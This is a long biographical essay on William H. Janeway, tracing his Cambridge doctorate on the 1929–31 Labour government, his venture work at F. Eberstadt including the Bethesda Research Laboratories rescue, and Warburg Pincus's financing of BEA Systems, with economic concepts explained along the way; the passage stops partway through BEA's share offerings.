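# William H. Janeway: a professional biography, from Cambridge economics to Warburg Pincus venture investing

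## Princeton, Cambridge and a thesis on the crisis of 1929–1931

William H. Janeway, born in New York in 1943, is an American economist and venture capitalist. He earned a doctorate at Cambridge and spent about thirty-five years in finance, chiefly as head of technology investing at the private equity firm Warburg Pincus. He then returned to Cambridge to teach and write about how economies pay for innovation.

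Janeway worked in venture capital, in which investors put money into young private companies in return for shares, hoping that a few large successes will outweigh many losses. Much of the money comes from limited partners, who invest in a fund but do not manage it. In a 2013 Carnegie Council talk, *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy*, Janeway described how cash flows from limited partners to the fund and then to the companies. Any returns flow back the same way. The best-known way for a fund to get its money out is an initial public offering, in which a private company sells shares to the public for the first time and lists them on a stock exchange, where its early backers can also sell theirs.

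Janeway's father, Eliot Janeway, was a political economist who wrote and advised on the dealings between Washington, Wall Street and the wider economy. According to his curriculum vitae, William Janeway studied at Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School and graduated in 1965 as valedictorian. In a Rebellion Research interview, *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy's Author Bill Janeway Offers Some Context*, he recalled writing his undergraduate thesis on Herbert Hoover's economic policies and their failure in the financial crisis that brought on the Great Depression.

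Janeway had already studied the Depression in the summer of 1964, when he worked as research assistant to Lester Chandler, a Princeton specialist in money and banking. In *Keynes, Minsky, and Me*, Janeway (2026) recalls that the two made a rough calculation of the deficit the federal government would have had to run in 1933 to be consistent with full employment. The answer was about three times total federal spending in 1932. Even with the right ideas, a government that small could not have steadied the economy without first becoming much bigger.

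### Keynes's students

Janeway went to Pembroke College, Cambridge, in 1965 on a Marshall Scholarship, which the British government awards to American graduates. He went because of John Maynard Keynes, the Cambridge economist who argued in *The General Theory* (1936) that total spending determines employment and that mass unemployment can persist in a market economy. Keynes had died in 1946, but his circle still taught there. Richard Kahn, his leading student and academic executor, supervised Janeway's doctorate. In a 2021 speech published by the Janeway Institute at Cambridge, Janeway also named as members of the circle Joan Robinson and Nicholas Kaldor, who had both extended Keynes's ideas to long-run growth, and Piero Sraffa, a critic of the standard theory of prices.

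Kahn's best-known contribution, which Janeway credited to him on Bloomberg Radio, is the multiplier, the ratio of the final change in national income to the initial change in spending that caused it. Suppose a government pays £10 million to unemployed workers to build roads, and people spend half of any extra income on goods made at home, while the other half goes into savings, taxes and imports. The road builders' spending then gives shopkeepers and manufacturers £5 million of new income. They spend £2.5 million of that, the next recipients spend £1.25 million, and so on. The total is £20 million, so the multiplier is 2. In general, if people spend a share *c* of extra income at home, the multiplier is 1/(1 − *c*), so a share of three quarters would make it 4. The result depends on there being idle workers and factories, since otherwise the extra spending mostly pushes up prices. The multiplier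 also applies to spending cuts, so cutting road building by £10 million would reduce national income by £20 million.

Keynes's view of investment starts from the fact that people cannot know some things about the future. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn next year, but it can estimate how many from long records and set a premium. A company deciding whether to build a factory has no such records. Keynes's examples, which Janeway quotes, include the chance of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the moment when a new invention becomes obsolete. On such matters, Keynes wrote, "We simply do not know." Economists use the term radical uncertainty for situations in which nobody can give the possible outcomes of a decision reliable probabilities.

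People hold cash, even though it earns nothing, as insurance against what they cannot foresee, and interest is their reward for parting with it. When confidence fails, savers hold on to cash and companies put off investing, often at the same time. The fall in investment then reduces spending in the rest of the economy through the multiplier.

### A government on the gold standard

Janeway's doctoral subject was partly the result of a change in the rules on access to British public records. Harold Wilson's government had shortened the closure period from fifty years to thirty, and the papers of the Labour government of 1929–1931 became available on 1 January 1968. Janeway spent 1968 and 1969 working nine to five in the Public Record Office in London, according to *Apprenticeship* (2012), the first chapter of his book *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy*. His dissertation, which a library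 catalogue lists as Janeway (1971), *Economic Policy of the Second Labour Government, 1929-31*, remained unpublished. He drew on it a quarter of a century later for a journal article, *The 1931 Sterling Crisis and The Independence of the Bank of England* (1996), which sets out the government's predicament and his reading of it.

Ramsay MacDonald's Labour Party took office in 1929 with 288 seats, the most of any party but short of a majority, so it could govern only as long as enough Liberals allowed it to. It also inherited the gold standard, under which the Bank of England bought and sold gold at a fixed price in pounds, anyone could ship gold in or out of the country, and the Bank's gold reserve governed the national money supply. Britain had returned to this system in 1925 at the pre-war rate of $4.86 to the pound, which Gresham College's *The Great Depression and its Legacy* also describes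 as overvalued. At that rate, coal priced at £1 a ton cost a foreign buyer $4.86. If that was too expensive, the mine had to lower its price in pounds because the exchange rate was fixed, and sooner or later that meant lowering wages. Keynes attacked the decision at once, arguing that Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, had committed himself to forcing down wages with no idea how to do it.

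When gold drained away, the Bank traditionally raised Bank rate, its own lending rate. Higher interest rates attracted foreign deposits but also made borrowing more expensive for British firms, and Britain had more than a million unemployed for most of the 1920s. The Bank was therefore reluctant to raise the rate. Between the start of 1926 and the end of 1928, it changed the rate only once, in 1927.

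Unemployment was concentrated in the old export trades of coal, steel, shipbuilding, engineering and textiles. In June 1929 these industries had 470,000 people out of work, 40 percent of the total, though they accounted for only a quarter of insured workers. When the world slump arrived, unemployment rose from 1.2 million to 1.6 million by March 1930 and to 2.5 million a year later. Contributions no longer covered benefits, so the Unemployment Insurance Fund borrowed the difference, and Parliament repeatedly raised the fund's borrowing limit, from £40 million to £115 million by June 1931.

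That borrowing became part of the quarrel over the budget. Philip Snowden, Labour's chancellor, believed in balanced budgets as firmly as any Conservative, and by his strict definition revenue had to cover spending and also repay at least £50 million of debt a year. In January 1931 he warned the cabinet of a deficit of perhaps £40 million in the current year and £50 million or even £70 million in the next. Some people replied that there was no real deficit, since the debt repayments more than offset it. Snowden called this completely fallacious. He argued that most of the repayments were contractual, that the Unemployment Fund's borrowing ought to count as well, and that diverting the repayments would lower the price of all government securities.

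Kahn's arithmetic shows why cuts were a poor cure. Suppose the multiplier is 2, as in the road-building example, and each pound of lost income costs the government 20 pence in lower taxes and higher benefits. A £50 million cut in public works then reduces national income by £100 million and saves the government only £30 million.

The Treasury held that public borrowing would squeeze out private investment. With so many people idle this made no sense, Janeway told the interviewer Lynn Parramore, and Keynes won the argument on logic but lost it on policy. Keynes's opponents then argued instead that businessmen and investors did not trust the government to spend well, so a spending programme would frighten them and defeat itself. A multiplier calculation does not settle that objection, which concerns what lenders believe, and by 1931 Britain depended heavily on lenders.

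### How the crisis ended

In the spring of 1931 the Credit-Anstalt, a large Viennese bank, failed. Depositors panicked across central Europe, Germany suspended free dealings in gold, and on 13 July the run reached London. Two official reports made matters worse. One, from a committee on finance and industry, drew attention to how little London could quickly raise to meet foreign claims. The other, from a committee dominated by accountants and businessmen, was published at the start of August and contained what the Bank of England's historian R. S. Sayers called a grossly exaggerated forecast of the budget deficit.

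The Bank borrowed £25 million in dollars and £25 million in francs to defend the pound, and pressed ministers to cut spending. Its officials met MacDonald at least eight times in two weeks. When the money ran low, further credit had to come from private bankers in New York, who wanted proof that Britain would put its finances in order. Everyone involved except part of the cabinet agreed that this meant cutting unemployment benefit. The cabinet split over the cut, and the government fell on 23 August. MacDonald and Snowden broke with their party to lead a "National" government that relied mainly on Conservative votes.

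The new government obtained £80 million in fresh credits and Snowden introduced an emergency budget, as investors had wanted. But the run resumed on 16 September, and reports of a mutiny over pay cuts in the Royal Navy and fear that a more radical Labour Party might win the coming election made it worse. With the credits exhausted, Britain left the gold standard on 20 September. With no fixed exchange rate to defend, the Bank could keep interest rates low, and the British recovery began years before the American one.

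Janeway's 1996 article argues that the war had reduced the Bank of England to a manager of government debt, which set interest rates to suit the Treasury's needs. The Bank wanted to restore the gold standard largely to escape that role. But defending gold meant keeping the confidence of people who could move their money overnight, so the Bank became dependent on the capital markets instead. This account differs from the "bankers' ramp" that Labour politicians long suspected, a plot by financiers to bring them down. In a later preface, Janeway says the article revised his thesis in one important respect: he no longer thought that the Bank had played an independent part in forcing austerity on the government.

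His best evidence is that the Bank did not consider raising Bank rate sharply, even when the run resumed in mid-September. It would have done so if it had seriously meant to push British costs down to match the exchange rate. Nor did anyone ask the National government for deflation beyond Snowden's budget. Janeway concludes that the benefit cut was a gesture meant to influence investors' psychology, and that no gesture could have saved the exchange rate for long.

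That last point is open to doubt. The political scientist James Ashley Morrison, working from several archives, has challenged the usual account in which events "forced" the Bank off gold. He found that its officials disagreed about how to respond to the flight from sterling. If they disagreed, they had choices, and "captive" may be too strong. Janeway's article relies heavily on Sayers for what happened inside the Bank, so Morrison's archival evidence deserves weight. It weakens the claim that the cuts were theatre less, because that claim rests on how the Bank handled interest rates.

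### Three lessons and four interviews

Janeway says he took three lessons from Cambridge. *Defeating the dark forces of ignorance*, a University of Cambridge article about his and his wife's gifts to the university, lists them as uncertainty, coordination failure, and the interdependence of finance and the real economy of jobs and production. Coordination failure means that people who each act sensibly can together produce a result that all of them regret. In August 1931, for example, it was prudent for a depositor to pull money out of London, but thousands of depositors doing so broke the system that kept the pound at $4.86. The same crisis showed the interdependence of finance and the real economy, as a bank failure in Vienna had within months brought down a British cabinet over unemployment benefits. In his 2021 speech, Janeway spoke of the system's "fragility" instead of coordination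 failure, but the concern is much the same. He has also said that knowing how 1929 ended helped him decide to sell technology shares in 1999.

Janeway had expected to teach economics in the United States. He had lost interest in a Washington career after two summers, 1965 and 1966, as an intern with the Senate Finance Committee while the Vietnam War undid Lyndon Johnson's domestic programme. During a Christmas vacation near the end of his archive work, he interviewed at Princeton, Yale, Harvard and MIT. According to *Apprenticeship*, all four economics departments were encouraging but suggested that he might be more comfortable in politics, government or history.

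It was a fair reading of a candidate who had spent two years with cabinet papers. It was also a sign of where economics was heading, which was Janeway's own reason for leaving. In the account he gave Bloomberg Radio, he left because of rational expectations, the theory that people forecast the economy as well as the available information allows, and so anticipate government policy and offset it. He could not face teaching this to "innocent undergraduates". He had been trained to think that investors cannot know the future, and from that standpoint the theory assumes away the main problem.

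The dates fit poorly, though, because Janeway places the triumph of rational expectations in the Reagan era, a decade after he left, in *Keynes, Minsky, and Me*. There and in the Institute for New Economic Thinking interview *What Is the Janeway Institute?*, he says he refused to teach the doctrine of Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow at MIT around 1970. They accepted that governments could maintain full employment and then treated the rest of the economy as a set of smoothly working competitive markets. Joan Robinson called this "bastard Keynesianism". Janeway's complaint is the same in both versions, that the theories leave out radical uncertainty, but the MIT version is a more believable account of what a new graduate faced at the time.

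This is Janeway's own account, given some four decades or more later. In the same interview he misremembers MacDonald's administration as the first majority Labour government, which his own article contradicts. The degrees and the dissertation are on record, but he is the only source for the four interviews and for his reasons. The book dates his move to Wall Street to 1970, when his dissertation was still unfinished.

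## F. Eberstadt: from investment banker to venture investor, 1971–1988

According to Janeway's curriculum vitae, he joined F. Eberstadt & Co., a New York investment bank, in 1971 as an associate in corporate finance. He became a partner in 1975 and director of corporate finance in 1979. Investment bankers of the time were mostly agents, who earned fees for arranging other people's investments. At Eberstadt, Janeway moved from this role to that of a principal, who invests capital and bears the gains or losses. He did so largely because a company whose shares he had sold to his clients nearly went bankrupt.

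Janeway told Rebellion Research that he "stumbled" into the firm, which plays down a family connection. Ferdinand Eberstadt, who founded it in 1931, had known Janeway since Janeway was a boy and, together with Eliot Janeway, steered him towards writing his doctorate on economic policy in crises. During the Second World War, Eberstadt had directed the system that allocated steel, aluminium and copper among American manufacturers. He died in 1969, so Janeway never worked under him.

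The firm specialised in chemicals, drugs, electronics and computing, industries that grew out of science. Its analysts studied companies in these fields for pension funds, insurers and other institutions, which paid for the research indirectly by buying and selling shares through Eberstadt. The New York Stock Exchange fixed the commission, so brokers competed on research instead of price. The firm earned more than $2,000 on a block of 10,000 shares, at a little over 20 cents a share. The exchange ended fixed commissions on 1 May 1975, and by the mid-1980s the same trade brought in less than $1,000.

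In 1979 two partners, Pike Sullivan and Ed Giles, rebuilt the firm around its analysts, whose knowledge it now had to use to earn fees from companies as well. Eberstadt's analysts told its bankers which companies to approach, whereas larger banks kept their analysts away from corporate clients in case the analysts said something awkward.

Janeway's main business in the new firm was what he called the post-venture private placement. After 1973 stock market investors had little interest in young companies, and few could go public. Eberstadt sold their shares privately to its best clients, among them State Farm, Swiss banks and Scottish investment trusts. The buyers could not easily resell the shares, so they paid at least 40 percent less than the market price of a similar listed company. One of the companies Eberstadt financed this way, IMED, made computer-controlled pumps for intravenous drugs.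 It had revenue of $35 million and operating profit of $7 million, and Eberstadt valued it at $50 million. About two years later Warner-Lambert bought it for $465 million.

Pricing such shares took judgement, as Janeway had learned when he valued private companies for estates and tax cases. He would value a company in three ways, by forecasting its cash flows, comparing it with listed companies and estimating what a buyer would pay. The skill was in getting the three values to within about 10 percent of each other, because a wider gap looked arbitrary and a narrower one looked rigged. Through this work, he stopped believing that a company had one true value.

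### From the oil shock to Xerox PARC

Janeway became interested in computers through the failure of economic forecasting models in the 1970s. Economists had fitted the models' equations to only about twenty-five years of statistics, for example on how far investment fell when interest rates rose. After the 1973 oil embargo, inflation, interest rates and exchange rates all moved outside the range of that data. If interest rates had never gone above 8 percent, the data could not show what companies would do at 12 percent. In papers for Eberstadt's clients, Janeway called this "the database problem".

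In 1975, while looking for another method, Janeway came across a group of young modellers who had worked at MIT on *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome. Its computer model projected that the world would run out of resources, but it did not include prices. Economists objected that scarcity raises prices, which reduces demand and makes substitutes worth developing. The group, led by Nathaniel Mass, was now building a model of the American economy that included prices and banks. They gave each simulated participant only the information and choices that its real counterpart would have, and the computer calculated the combined result. Janeway told clients in 1977 that such a model was for exploring how an economy might behave and had little immediate use in prediction. Mass's group tried to sell forecasts from it anyway and failed, because customers cared only about short-term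 accuracy.

Janeway had learned that computers could run simulations as well as add up numbers. He next became curious about artificial intelligence, and through it met John Seely Brown, a computer scientist who later directed Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). Brown got him informal access to PARC, where he tried the Xerox Star, a desktop computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, and saw such machines networked with others built for particular jobs.

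Most companies then relied on IBM mainframes or on minicomputers from firms such as Digital Equipment. Their users sat at what Janeway, on Bloomberg Radio, called "dumb terminals", which left all the computing to the central machine. Each manufacturer's equipment and software worked only with that manufacturer's other products, so customers had to keep buying from the same supplier at a high price. A desktop computer could take over much of the work that companies bought central machines to do. If manufacturers also agreed on common standards for connecting machines, customers could buy each part from a different firm.

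The Star was too expensive to do this itself, and Xerox was slow to pursue the idea. Its managers knew what $20 million spent on more copier engineers and salesmen would earn, while a new computing venture might take five years to show a profit. The founders of Adobe and 3Com left PARC to start their own companies. Xerox didn't work out until the late 1980s that it could give departing staff its patents in return for about 20 percent of the new business. Janeway called his early look at PARC "a kind of unfair advantage", and it later shaped his investments against IBM at Warburg Pincus.

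### The expert-systems boom

The artificial intelligence that Janeway sought around 1980 consisted mainly of expert systems, programs that apply human specialists' decision rules. Rhines (1985), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the aim as capturing all the knowledge of someone who had mastered a field. Programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as if-then rules. The program compared the rules with the facts of a case, added each conclusion to the facts and repeated this until it reached an answer.

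Janeway's colleague Phil Meyer had noticed that Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, had hired a team of AI researchers. Schlumberger made its money by lowering instruments into wells and having experts interpret the readings, and it hoped to automate part of that interpretation. One rule might be that if a layer of rock is porous and conducts electricity poorly, it probably holds oil or gas and not salt water. A second rule could combine that conclusion with the thickness of the layer and recommend a test.

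Meyer and Janeway spent a year or more visiting laboratories and start-ups, and in March 1983 Eberstadt sponsored a colloquium on the subject at MIT. Brown spoke there about a high road, on which computers would learn to think like people, and a low road of gradual improvements in how people and computers work together. He expected the high road to fail, but the work done on it to help the low road. Janeway spoke about valuing new ventures. He said that a pocket calculator already made it easy to produce a forecast to justify any price, "and then came VisiCalc", the first electronic spreadsheet. His chapter *Financing the Future* appeared in 1984 in a book on the commercial uses of AI.

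The boom continued without Eberstadt. In January 1986 the news agency AP (1986) counted about 600 companies, many with only 10 or 15 people, developing "thinking" computers for clients. Ford had just signed a $14 million agreement for programs to approve credit applications and diagnose brake faults.

Janeway says his firm and its clients lost no money on AI, largely thanks to Brown. The two men agreed that an expert does more than follow rules; he also notices which details matter in a particular case and uses experience to interpret them. A program can reject a borrower whose income fell last year, for instance, but a good loan officer would ask why it fell. In Janeway's view, the builders of expert systems had tried to reproduce experts, but their programs were more like apprentices who could only follow rules.

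Apprentices can still be useful, and Ford had chosen fairly routine tasks. Janeway told Rebellion Research that expert systems survive inside almost all software that looks up what to do under conditions defined in advance. The promise to replace human judgement failed. In a 1997 report on a seminar with Patrick Winston, the former head of MIT's AI laboratory, MIT News described businesses as having moved from "replacing humans" to "making people smarter", which is close to Brown's low road. Janeway was criticising rules written by hand, and he only later took up programs that learn from data.

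### Bethesda Research Laboratories

In 1977 Eberstadt considered investing in Genentech, the genetic engineering company, and decided against it. A new drug would take so long to develop that no such company could expect to cover its costs within the life of a venture fund. Bethesda Research Laboratories, in Maryland, looked safer because it sold enzymes and other materials to everyone in the field, including the National Institutes of Health. In 1981 Eberstadt sold about $20 million of Bethesda's common stock to clients. The money was supposed to last about two years, until the company's income covered its costs.

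Barely three months later, in January 1982, Janeway learned that the founders had spent the money on staff, equipment and buildings. His clients could find no buyers for their shares and, without a board seat, could not give the company orders. They held common stock, which ranks behind the preferred shares that venture capitalists usually buy. A venture firm did have a board seat, but it had missed the problem too. Janeway does not name the firm. NEA's *Bethesda Research Labs* page dates NEA's first investment in the company to 1980 but does not mention a board seat.

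The clients had enough money to save Bethesda but no reason to give its founders any more. After a sleepless weekend, Janeway called Fred Adler, a New York lawyer turned venture capitalist who was known for rescuing failing companies. He offered Adler 10 percent of Bethesda if they could get control of it and refinance it, though he had no power yet to give away its shares. Adler accepted, even though his junior partners objected that he had obligations to his own fund.

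They then had to deal with the venture firm. New investors would need many shares for their money, which would shrink everyone else's stake. Someone with 2 million of a company's 10 million shares owns 20 percent, but only 10 percent after the company issues another 10 million. The venture firm had contractual protection against this but gave it up because the alternative was bankruptcy.

The founders still controlled the company, so Janeway and a partner went to Bethesda's offices with an emergency loan that would transfer control to the new investors. Without the loan, the company could not pay its staff the next day. The founders refused until well after dark. They signed after the owner of a warehouse Bethesda rented sent word that he would cut off the power to its biological stock unless he had his overdue rent by morning. Eberstadt's clients put in another $5.5 million, Adler took charge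 of a new executive committee, and Janeway joined the board.

Robert Halasz's company history, *Life Technologies, Inc*, supports part of this story. Adler said that Bethesda had been within a week to ten days of filing for bankruptcy in 1982. He laid off about half of its 500 employees and dropped unprofitable products. In 1983 the company merged with GIBCO, a subsidiary of the Dexter Corporation, to form Life Technologies, which had sales of $91.4 million that year. GIBCO alone had sales of $77.3 million the year before, so Bethesda was much smaller. Life Technologies went public in 1986, and Janeway says his investors made an attractive profit. Halasz credits Adler with the rescue and does not mention Eberstadt, so the profit, the $20 million and the night of negotiations are known only from Janeway's account.

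Janeway called the lesson "Cash and Control". Cash gives an investor time to find out what has gone wrong, and control allows the investor to use that time, by replacing managers or cutting costs. At Bethesda his clients had cash without control, while the venture firm had a board seat but not enough cash. The situation was an example of Keynes's radical uncertainty, and insurance would not have helped. An insurer would have known no more about the founders than Eberstadt did, so it would have had to guess or charge an enormous premium.

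Eberstadt made a similar mistake the same year. In June 1982 it raised about $10 million for MicroPro International, which made the word processor WordStar. In the quarter to November, MicroPro lost $1.5 million on revenue of $6.3 million. Adler, already MicroPro's main backer, took control, cut about a fifth of the staff and got Eberstadt's clients 250,000 extra shares as compensation. This time the change of control was enough, without new money. MicroPro went public in March 1984 at a valuation of $125 million. Both investments turned out well, but Eberstadt's analysts, who knew a good deal about enzymes and software, had twice failed to see how badly a company was run.

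### The sale to Robert Fleming

These rescues pushed Janeway towards investing as a principal. Eberstadt set up a partnership, Post-Venture Capital, that let clients commit money in advance and leave the choice of investments to the firm. But most of Eberstadt's business was still in placements, and John Vogelstein of Warburg Pincus kept turning those down. He told Janeway that the companies were interesting but that his firm did not make passive investments, without control or a board seat.

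The placements were also losing their advantage. By the autumn of 1982, young companies could again raise money on the stock market. When Janeway proposed a second financing for Daisy Systems, which made software for designing electronics, Adler told him that a rival banker had offered "Janeway-plus-10 percent". Daisy stayed with Eberstadt, but Eberstadt's clients could no longer count on a large discount.

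Meanwhile, falling commissions were undermining the research on which the rest of the firm's business depended. To become a venture capital firm, Eberstadt would have had to dismiss more than half of its partners and employees, because the fees from two small funds could not pay for them. It would also have lost its brokerage business, the source of its relationships with investors. In September 1985 the partners agreed to sell the firm to Robert Fleming & Company, a London bank and long-standing client that wanted an American base. Janeway stayed on as an executive vice president of the renamed firm, Eberstadt Fleming, until he joined Warburg Pincus in 1988.

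### Minsky and "Doing Capitalism"

Janeway met the economist Hyman Minsky in the mid-1980s, while visiting a cousin in St. Louis who sat with Minsky on the board of a local bank. Minsky had a first degree in mathematics from Chicago (Papadimitriou and Wray 1997) and had spent much of his career on Keynes. He treated every business as a small bank, with money coming in from its assets and money promised to its creditors, and judged its risk by how well the two matched.

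Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million at 8 percent and must repay $10 million of it this year, so it has to pay $18 million including interest. If it earns $20 million, it can pay everything, which Minsky called hedge finance. If it earns $12 million, it can pay the interest but must borrow again to make the full repayment. This is speculative finance, because the company depends on lenders being willing to renew. If it earns only $5 million, it must borrow even to pay the interest, and its debt grows. Minsky called this Ponzi finance.

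A company can move from one condition to the next without doing anything differently. If the company earning $12 million had to renew its whole loan at 13 percent, its interest would rise to $13 million and it would be in Ponzi finance. Minsky, who described stability as destabilising, thought that long prosperity made this more likely, because each good year encouraged borrowers and lenders to accept a smaller margin of safety.

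Minsky's "survival constraint" describes Bethesda in January 1982 even better. A company with payments due must raise the cash from operations, new shares, loans or asset sales. Bethesda could not raise cash in any of these ways on its own. Janeway has written that Adler taught him this in practice while Minsky was teaching him the theory, but by his own dates Adler's lesson came a few years before Minsky's.

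Minsky also sponsored the paper that Janeway gave to the Association for Evolutionary Economics in December 1985, three months after the sale of the firm. Janeway recalls that it compared the venture capitalist with the financiers described by Fernand Braudel, Karl Marx, Joseph Schumpeter and Keynes. Marx had summed up the merchant's trade as M–C–M′, in which the merchant buys commodities with money and sells them for more. Janeway let the C stand for "company". A venture capitalist buys into a company and later sells his shares to the public or to a larger firm, but unlike a merchant, he may have to rescue what he bought before he can sell it. In *Doing Capitalism*, Janeway (2009) introduced a revised version of the paper by taking up the economist Carlota Perez's complaint that Schumpeter's followers had studied the entrepreneur and neglected the financier.

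Janeway (1986) wrote *Doing Capitalism* in response to a remark by Braudel, a historian of early capitalism, that the most advanced capitalists never had to confine themselves to one line of business. He recognised his own firm in this. Janeway wrote that he and his colleagues were both venture capitalists and investment bankers. They raised money for technology companies and then arranged public offerings or mergers so that the founding investors, "often ourselves", could sell.

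## Warburg Pincus: information technology investing from 1988

Janeway joined Warburg Pincus in July 1988. The New York private equity firm, then a little over twenty years old, pooled money from pension funds, universities and other limited partners to buy large stakes in companies. It claims to be the oldest private equity firm in the United States, according to Fortune (2025). Lionel Pincus ran the firm and John Vogelstein directed its investments. The firm backed start-ups, but also bought established companies and turned round failing ones, so its partners were used to taking charge of companies.

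Vogelstein had turned down Janeway's Eberstadt deals because they came without control or a board seat. Janeway could now ask for both, and he could draw on a large fund if a company ran short of money. He and the firm's other partners took a share of their funds' profits instead of a fee on each deal. The share was 15 percent in the fund that later backed BEA Systems, Janeway's best investment, according to the company's *Form SB-2 Registration Statement* (1997). On *Episode 194* of the Rational Reminder podcast, Janeway recalled that Pincus thought of the investor as part relative, part priest and part therapist to the founder. The job sometimes included persuading the founder to step aside.

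### Equity capital and control

In *The Economic Significance of Equity Capital*, a paper for a Levy Institute conference, Janeway (1991) explained why he thought control mattered. He argued against Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller's theorem that a company's value does not depend on how much it borrows.

Suppose a company with no debt earns $10 million a year and investors value its shares at $100 million. If it borrows $50 million at 6 percent and buys back half the shares, lenders receive $3 million a year and the remaining shareholders $7 million. The two groups split the same $10 million, so under the theorem the company is still worth $100 million. The result assumes that investors can always sell at a fair price and that bankruptcy costs nothing.

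Janeway replied that buyers disappear when sellers most need them, as they had in the stock market crash of October 1987. Bankruptcy also changes what an investor has to pay. If a company owes $100 million and its bonds trade at 40 cents on the dollar, someone putting in new money cannot treat the debt as $40 million, because the bondholders can still claim the full $100 million before shareholders receive anything. The investor must get them to accept less, by negotiation or in court.

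His third complaint was about the leveraged buyouts of the 1980s, in which investors bought companies mostly with borrowed money. Their fees often came close to or exceeded the cash they had put in, so they could profit from closing a deal even if the company did badly afterwards.

Shareholders in a listed company have little influence over its managers but can sell whenever they like. Venture investors need more influence because they may be unable to sell for years. Janeway described himself as prepared "to forego liquidity and to accept strategic responsibility" for the companies his firm controlled. He also saw a drawback to going public. A listed company raises capital more cheaply, but it can no longer negotiate the value of the shares it needs to reward staff and buy other companies.

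Defenders of the theorem use it as a benchmark to show which real-world obstacles matter, and most of Janeway's objections point to such obstacles. He relied on his own experience and offered no data, but the paper does describe how he went on to invest.

### The case against IBM

In 1988 IBM still dominated business computing. In his book chapter *The road to BEA* (2012), Janeway describes the opportunity of the next decade as hardly visible at the time. He had seen networks of smaller machines at Xerox PARC and among Eberstadt's clients, but these served engineers and scientists, a much smaller market.

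Warburg Pincus's technology investors concluded that IBM could not keep charging so much more than its rivals. Companies had begun to buy cheaper servers from Sun Microsystems and cheaper databases from Oracle. But banks and airlines still trusted only mainframes with their most important work, because the new systems broke down more often and lacked much of the software that kept a mainframe running. For about a decade, Warburg Pincus invested in companies that could supply what was missing.

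OpenVision, one of these companies, sold software for managing and backing up networks of such machines. In 1997 it merged into VERITAS, which made data storage software. According to Rebellion Research, Warburg Pincus invested about $50 million and eventually distributed VERITAS shares worth $750 million to its limited partners. Janeway's interests extended beyond the IBM strategy. By January 1997 he also sat on the boards of the chipmaker Zilog and of Maxis, the publisher of the game *SimCity*.

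### BEA and the line of equity

In the autumn of 1994 Janeway began talking to Bill Coleman, an executive at Sun, about software that would let a network of servers do a mainframe's work. Coleman's partners were Ed Scott, who ran sales at the server maker Pyramid Technology, and Alfred Chuang, an engineer at Sun. The three men incorporated a company in January 1995 and named it BEA after their first initials.

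Accounts of the talks differ. In Bloomberg's *An Interview With Bill Janeway* (2016), Janeway said his firm had been considering the same idea for five years. He recalled suggesting that the founders look for existing software to buy, since writing their own would take three or four years. Bell, a trade journalist, reported in 1997 that Warburg Pincus was lukewarm at first and told the founders to come back with a detailed plan. The founders also remembered deciding on their own to buy software. Chuang thought writing it would take three years and that no large company would trust its business to an untried product. Both sides may have thought of buying software, but the only evidence that Janeway suggested it is his own account.

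His other contribution is better documented. Venture investors usually fund a company in rounds about a year apart, and the price of each round depends partly on the stock market. Suppose a company needs $10 million for its second year. If investors value it at $30 million before investing, they receive a quarter of the shares. If the market has fallen and they value it at $10 million, they receive half, even if the company has done everything it promised.

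Janeway's alternative was the line of equity, share capital that the company draws on as it needs money. The investor and founders estimate how much the business will need before it can support itself, and agree the price and availability of all of it at the start. Janeway called this "fully funded" investing in *Alternative Models of the Venture Investing Process*, a set of slides from 2003. The company can still fail as a business, but it should not fail because of a bad year on the stock market. The arrangement also helped BEA negotiate, because its founders could offer to buy something without first spending six months raising money.

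The contract that Warburg Pincus signed on 28 September 1995 with BEA Enterprises (1995), as the company was then called, partly supports this. Warburg Pincus paid $14 million that day and made five more purchases over the next year, bringing the total to $46.5 million. The prices of the two classes of preferred share stayed at $1.70 and $1.00. The contract also set aside a fixed number of shares for Warburg Pincus, which would have cost $50,000,200 at those prices, so the two sides had evidently priced the whole $50 million at the start.

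But the contract did not oblige Warburg Pincus to pay it. After the first $14 million, each purchase needed both sides' agreement, and Warburg Pincus had to approve the terms of each acquisition in writing. A company with a line of credit can normally draw on it whenever it meets the agreed conditions, but BEA had to trust its investor to keep agreeing. Warburg Pincus therefore kept the main advantage of investing in rounds, which is being able to stop.

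The fixed price probably also left the founders with a smaller part of the company than a separate round with new investors would have. In September 1996 Warburg Pincus was still paying $1.70 for a preferred share that converted into two common shares, or 85 cents per common share. Between November and mid-January, BEA granted stock options at an average price of $5.35 a common share, and new investors would probably have paid much more than 85 cents.

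### Buying Tuxedo

BEA settled on Tuxedo, a program that engineers at AT&T's Bell Labs had written in the early 1980s. Tuxedo managed transactions, groups of changes that a computer system must make together or not at all. When a customer moves $500 from one bank to another, one database must subtract the money and another must add it. If a machine fails between the two steps, the $500 disappears. Transaction software first checks that both databases are ready, then tells them to record the change. If either is not ready, it cancels both changes.

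Tuxedo also spread requests across many machines, so thousands of people could use a system at once, and moved work away from failed machines. At Damark, a catalogue retailer, users switched to a working machine within 30 seconds. Britain's Employment Service used Tuxedo to connect 1,067 job centres, which together handled more than five million transactions a day.

AT&T had sold Tuxedo with its Unix business to Novell, which mostly sold boxed software through computer shops. Tuxedo needed trained engineers to install it, and Novell had few ways of selling such a product. In the summer of 1995 Warburg Pincus took options to buy two leading Tuxedo distributors and passed the options on to BEA. Scott then spent about six months persuading Novell to part with Tuxedo itself, and in February 1996 BEA acquired exclusive worldwide rights to it.

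Tuxedo cost about $90 million, nearly twice the line of equity Warburg Pincus had committed to BEA, and the firm had so far paid in only $25.5 million. BEA could afford it because Novell accepted instalments. At the start of 1997 BEA still owed $77 million, payable over two years, and would lose Tuxedo if it missed a payment. Warburg Pincus guaranteed payments to Novell, so it was risking more than the roughly $50 million that Janeway usually gives as the size of its investment.

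### Two share offerings and WebLogic

BEA grew quickly, but in the nine months to October 1996 it had a net loss of $86.2 million on revenue of $36.3 million. Of that loss, $62.2 million was an accounting charge for unfinished research at the businesses it had bought. It had $1.6 million in cash. In January 1997 Warburg Pincus offered BEA a further loan of up to $10 million at 11 percent, which Warburg Pincus could convert into shares when BEA went public. Janeway puts the total investment at $54 million, which would fit if Warburg Pincus converted about $7.5 million of the loan.

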